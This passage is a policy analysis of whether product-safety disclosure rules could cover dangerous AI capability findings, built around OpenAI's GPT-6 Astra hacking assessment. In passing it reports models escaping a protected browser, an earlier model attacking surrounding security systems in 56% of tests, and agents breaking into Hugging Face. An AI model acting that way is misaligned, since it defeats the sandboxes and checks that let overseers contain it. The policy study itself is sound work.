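SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It does not list unfairness or embarrassment as grounds, so Halden could not lawfully redact a poor result just because readers might misunderstand it.

The developer must also describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Halden might write that it had removed its testers' prompts because they could help people attack hospitals. Readers would then know that the prompts existed and why Halden had withheld them, and an official could later check whether the explanation was true.

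But the developer alone makes the first decision about what to withhold. A carmaker that wants to withhold part of a crash narrative has to send NHTSA a request, while SB 53 does not require Halden to ask the state's permission or send it the unredacted document. If Halden called an embarrassing result a trade secret, the attorney general might have no reason to investigate. The licensed auditors that California's expert panel recommended in November 2026 would reduce this problem by giving regulators their full findings.

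Halden could also get around the rule more easily by writing a vague summary, which SB 53 tolerates. A developer has to explain only what it redacts from a document, so if Halden left out the method and the success rate from the start, it would have no redactions to justify.

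## Which disclosure rules carry over to AI findings?

Most product-safety disclosure rules could work for dangerous-capability findings if lawmakers changed their triggers, which are now usually a sale, a defect or an injury. Section 6(b), which lets a company delay the release of its own report, most clearly fails to carry over. NHTSA's requirement that a carmaker set out what it knew and when needs the least change. OpenAI's finding about the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful test case for all these rules.

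### GPT-6 Astra under the product rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

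On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of testing and expert assessments. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the level on 1 September and gave some of the evidence. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs code in the Chrome browser, Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws. In another assessment, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI declined to give a release date on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview*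 (2026), and planned to limit the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first.

The dates below assume that OpenAI knew of the danger on 7 August, though it reached its conclusion the evening before and some of its staff may have seen alarming results earlier that week. OpenAI could also argue that it only suspected the danger until it confirmed the level on 1 September. The middle columns apply each rule as if it covered unreleased AI models and treated the finding as reportable.

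| Rule | Report due | Earliest publication | Remedy | Why no duty arose on 7 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC hazard report | 8 August | 23 August, and only with evidence from someone other than OpenAI | A recall, with no fixed date | OpenAI had not distributed the model, and it may not be a consumer product |
| FDA report of a serious, unexpected drug reaction | 22 August | Soon after the FDA receives the report | None follows automatically | The finding involved no harmful event |
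| FDA drug label | With the application for approval | On approval, which would have to come by 3 September | The FDA can refuse approval | AI models do not need approval |
| NHTSA defect report | 14 August | A few days after the report | A free repair, with no fixed date | The finding involved no vehicle and no clear defect |
| SB 53 | None, because a test result is not an incident | 3 September, in the transparency report | None | The duty to publish begins at release |

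OpenAI told the public on 7 August, 27 days before the release and ahead of all these deadlines, though none of the rules in the table required it to do so.

Under the CPSC's rules, the regulator would have had OpenAI's report on 8 August but would normally have needed OpenAI's consent to publish it. The agency could have issued a warning on 23 August if it had separate evidence, for example from a government tester, and had notified OpenAI on 8 August. A public health finding could have brought the warning forward by two weeks. In reality, even if Astra counted as a consumer product, OpenAI's report would not have been due until 4 September, the day after Astra's release.

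The NHTSA date depends on a generous reading that treats "cannot rule out" as a decision that the danger exists. If the five working days began on 1 September, they would end on 9 September because of Labor Day, six days after the model's release. The FDA's 30-day rule for medical devices would also put the report after the release, on 6 September.

A dispute over a label could take much longer. Suppose Astra had already been on sale, and the FDA had sent its first letter on 7 August. If OpenAI had resisted and everyone had used all the time available, the new warning would have reached its website on 30 November.

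SB 53 probably required OpenAI to cover the finding in its 3 September transparency report, because the Critical threshold concerns unsupervised attacks. OpenAI may also have had to send California a confidential summary at the end of September. OpenAI wrote that a misaligned model with these abilities could cause harm by itself during development, which is a risk from the company's own use of the model.

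This case does not show that developers will disclose such findings voluntarily, because announcing a dangerous hacking ability also advertises a powerful model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was working to make Astra generally available, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. A carmaker gets no similar benefit from announcing that its engines stall. A developer might be slower to announce that its safeguards had failed, or that a rival's model was safer.

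Some security specialists were unimpressed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that AI companies had warned for more than a year that safeguards were needed but had not adopted them. He wanted outside oversight.

### The rules one by one

| Rule | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
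| Early reporting clock | With a change | The CPSC's duty can begin before a company has proved a defect, which suits uncertain tests. For AI, the clock should start when a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, even if the model is unreleased. |
| Company's right to comment | With a change | Outsiders can easily misread a test. The developer should have a few days to correct mistakes, and the regulator should publish its reply, but a dispute should not stop publication. |
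| Company's power to delay | Fails | The people in danger may not be customers, and they have no say in whether the developer consents. |
| Public incident database | With a change | It could reveal patterns in incidents if it included figures on how much people use each model. Capability findings are too few and too varied to count in this way. |
| Label | With a change | System cards already describe risks. A regulator should be able to order a missing warning, and people who never use the model need to hear of the danger in some other way. |
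| Dated chronology of knowledge | Yes | It shows how long a company waited, and it need not contain anything useful to an attacker. |
| Confidential early data | With a change | Regulators could see a danger develop before release. They need experts to analyse the data, and a public summary so that others can question their conclusions. |
| Recall | With a change | A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not weights it has published. Officials would need the power to stop a release. |

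Starting the reporting clock at "cannot rule out" rather than at confirmation would have triggered the duty to report Astra 25 days earlier. Some reports would be false alarms, but that is acceptable if the immediate consequence is a confidential report. The CPSC already receives many reports that lead to no corrective action.

The more serious problem is that a developer can avoid producing findings it would have to report. Peloton received complaints about its treadmill whether it wanted them or not, but a developer learns what its model can do mainly by testing it. If a bad result creates legal duties, the developer has a reason to run fewer tests, choose easier ones or set its thresholds higher. A reporting deadline for AI therefore has to come with a duty to test, and someone outside the company has to be able to check the tests.

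Companies' right to comment on findings before publication is worth keeping because a true figure can mislead. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests that simulated a hacking benchmark, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had switched off the production safeguards for these tests, so the 56% does not describe how the earlier model behaved for ordinary users. A regulator that published the figure should print that explanation next to it. Checking such an explanation should take days at most.

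The best argument for letting companies delay disclosure is that they will otherwise tell the regulator less. There is little evidence of this in product safety, but the argument could be stronger for AI because a developer that fears publicity can choose not to run the test. Requiring developers to test deals with that problem more directly than letting them veto publication.

OpenAI said it was using coordinated disclosure for the two flaws Astra had found. Coordinated disclosure can justify waiting to publish the flaws, but not waiting to say that the model can find them.

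Gailmard, Spence and colleagues accept that a database of incident reports cannot show the size of a risk without base rates, such as how widely people use a model or how often they make a certain kind of request. This denominator problem also makes the FDA's device reports hard to interpret. It should be easier to solve for a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can count requests. Developers might regard those counts as a commercial secret, so lawmakers would have to require them to disclose the counts.

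**The label.** OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to Astra's system card. On 22 September it noted updates to some of the alignment tests, and on 29 September it added an appendix on a new kind of agent built on Astra. Readers can see that the card has changed since release, but OpenAI alone decides what to change.

A regulator might ask for a plainer statement of the remaining risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore did not refuse about one request in 12, although other safeguards might have stopped some of them. That figure would help a hospital decide how quickly to repair its software, but the hospital may have no reason to read the system card of a model it does not use.

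OpenAI's two posts give the dates of its provisional conclusion and its confirmation, but they date the first evidence only to "the past few days". A chronology like the one NHTSA requires would show when testers first saw a worrying result, when managers heard of it and when the company told any government agency, so readers would not have to assume that OpenAI knew on 7 August. The company would still choose which events to include, as carmakers do, so a regulator should be able to compare the chronology with internal records.

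NHTSA's handling of the ignition-switch defect shows that a regulator can hold a warning for years without understanding it. A regulator that receives confidential early data about AI models would run the same risk. It should therefore publish at least a short account of what it has received and which concerns it has closed, so that outside researchers can question its judgment.

**Recall.** Governments can have AI models suspended if a developer still controls them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Product law could supply a published standard for when officials can act and a clear way to appeal, which that episode seems to have lacked. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators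 have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

### How existing proposals would handle the finding

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the designs of 11 such systems. They propose requiring reports of only a narrow set of severe events at first, and allowing voluntary reports of less serious ones. Severe events would include safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches.

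Gailmard and colleagues write that an adverse-event report is "triggered by a realized event", so under their plan OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but not its finding about Astra. The best objection to relying on their plan alone is that by the time there is an event to report, someone may already have used the capability to do serious harm.

Gailmard and colleagues reasonably reply that a company has less room to interpret an event than an assessment of its own risks. For example, OpenAI wrote the threshold for Astra, ran most of the tests and judged the result, so a less candid company could have decided differently at each stage. Gailmard and colleagues also present event reporting as a complement to testing before release. These are good reasons to have event reports, but another rule would still have to cover the period before release.

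A reporting system can easily look more open than it is. The survey lists NHTSA's early warning programme as offering public access to data, although NHTSA keeps much of that data confidential.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, would go further. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint published in August, would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework covering five areas:

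- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- hacking;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- models that act outside human control.

For each area, the developer would have to state in its framework how it tests for the danger, which results require a response and when it will notify federal authorities. These duties would apply to models that a developer uses only internally, so a finding like Astra's could reach the government before release, which SB 53 does not ensure.

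The weak point is that the developer would write the notification rule. OpenAI could promise to notify officials only after it had confirmed the Critical level, which would let it withhold a suspicion for weeks. The group responds that a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every framework, and government examiners would check both the framework and the company's compliance with it. The examiners could also discover that a developer had failed to run a test. This is a good answer if the minimum standards include a notification deadline, but the blueprint does not set one for hacking.

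It does set a deadline for reporting on the automation of AI research. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. If the four-day deadline had also applied to hacking, OpenAI's report would have been due on 13 August. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the group returned to automation in October 2026 with a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

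In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding AI disclosure to public companies' reports to investors, and they put relevance and depth ahead of frequency. They are right to worry about quality, since a quarterly form can become routine. But AI companies are automating their research quickly enough that an annual report could be badly out of date. Investor reports would also leave out developers that are still private.

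Both main proposals would make some reports mandatory, protect commercial secrets and avoid punishing companies for honesty. They differ over how far to shield companies that report from penalties and lawsuits. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. Americans for Responsible Innovation would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, but would not give it immunity from state lawsuits for following the federal rules. The second approach seems better for capability findings, because people who have never dealt with the developer should not lose their right to sue it in exchange for a report they may never see.

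Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before halting a model. Under the blueprint, an emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An order issued before a hearing could wrongly halt a company's model, but the harm from a three-day interruption is small compared with the damage a capable attacker could do in that time.

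The Straits Times reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

### Which agency could understand the reports

A reporting duty for AI would produce far fewer reports than the FDA receives. OpenAI released its first model with a "High" hacking level in February 2026 and designated its first "Critical" one in September. Even counting several developers and other kinds of danger, a regulator might receive only dozens of important findings a year. To review them, it would need a few people who could tell whether a model had really broken out of a protected browser and whether the developer had made the test too easy.

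The CPSC is a poor choice, because its small staff already struggle with hazards that need specialist study.

The FTC, the consumer protection agency, has more relevant legal powers. A Senate measure would have it enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A House bill would have it write transparency rules for AI models, including on how companies handle requests about biological and nuclear weapons. But that bill would exempt "fully open-source" models (FedScoop, *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*), even though a warning before release matters most for those models.

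The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the FTC might also act against companies that break public promises, including those leading developers made in a voluntary agreement with the White House. The FTC could therefore be useful for punishing false reports, but judging whether a hacking test was sound takes a different skill.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is closer to having that skill. It reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CAISI to lead work on mandatory requirements, and wants a permanent office in the same department to enforce them. Separating these roles makes sense because companies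 may speak more freely to technical staff who do not also decide their penalties.

Money is the obvious difficulty. Gailmard and colleagues describe CAISI as underfunded and understaffed, and note that its predecessor had a budget of $10 million in 2024. Amazon, by comparison, invested $4 billion in Anthropic. The blueprint suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. Universities could also help. In the RADAR project, academic researchers working with regulators found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that trials and routine monitoring had missed.

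CAISI would still need a way to warn the people at risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already gives similar warnings about hacking. Gailmard and colleagues report that a pilot programme CISA launched in 2022 notified more than 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems. CISA could tell hospitals and software companies about a finding even if they had never heard of the model. It could not do the same for biological weapons, where health and security officials would have to decide whom to tell.

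The government may be able to start collecting reports without a new law from Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes using Title VII of the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to require reports on hacking and on weapons of mass destruction. CAISI and its parent agency would design the forms. This would be quicker than passing a new law, but a later administration could drop the requirement, and reports made for national defence might never become public.

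The government already keeps much of its work on AI risk secret. A 2026 executive order set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The White House also decided to share its framework for overseeing advanced models only with technology companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* objected that this shut out Congress, independent experts and the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

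Their objections concern the rules more than the reports. The group's own blueprint would keep most filings on AI research confidential, which is consistent with wanting public rules and some private data. But if the agency receiving a capability finding had no duty to publish anything, the public could know as little about the finding as it does about a Section 15(b) report. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the agency to announce, within a fixed number of days, that the finding exists and how serious it is.

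The agency should also collect only what it needs. A leak like the CPSC's accidental disclosures would be far more dangerous if it included working cyberattacks. A developer could send each attack to the people who maintain the affected software, as OpenAI said it was doing with Astra's two flaws, and tell the regulator only that it had done so.
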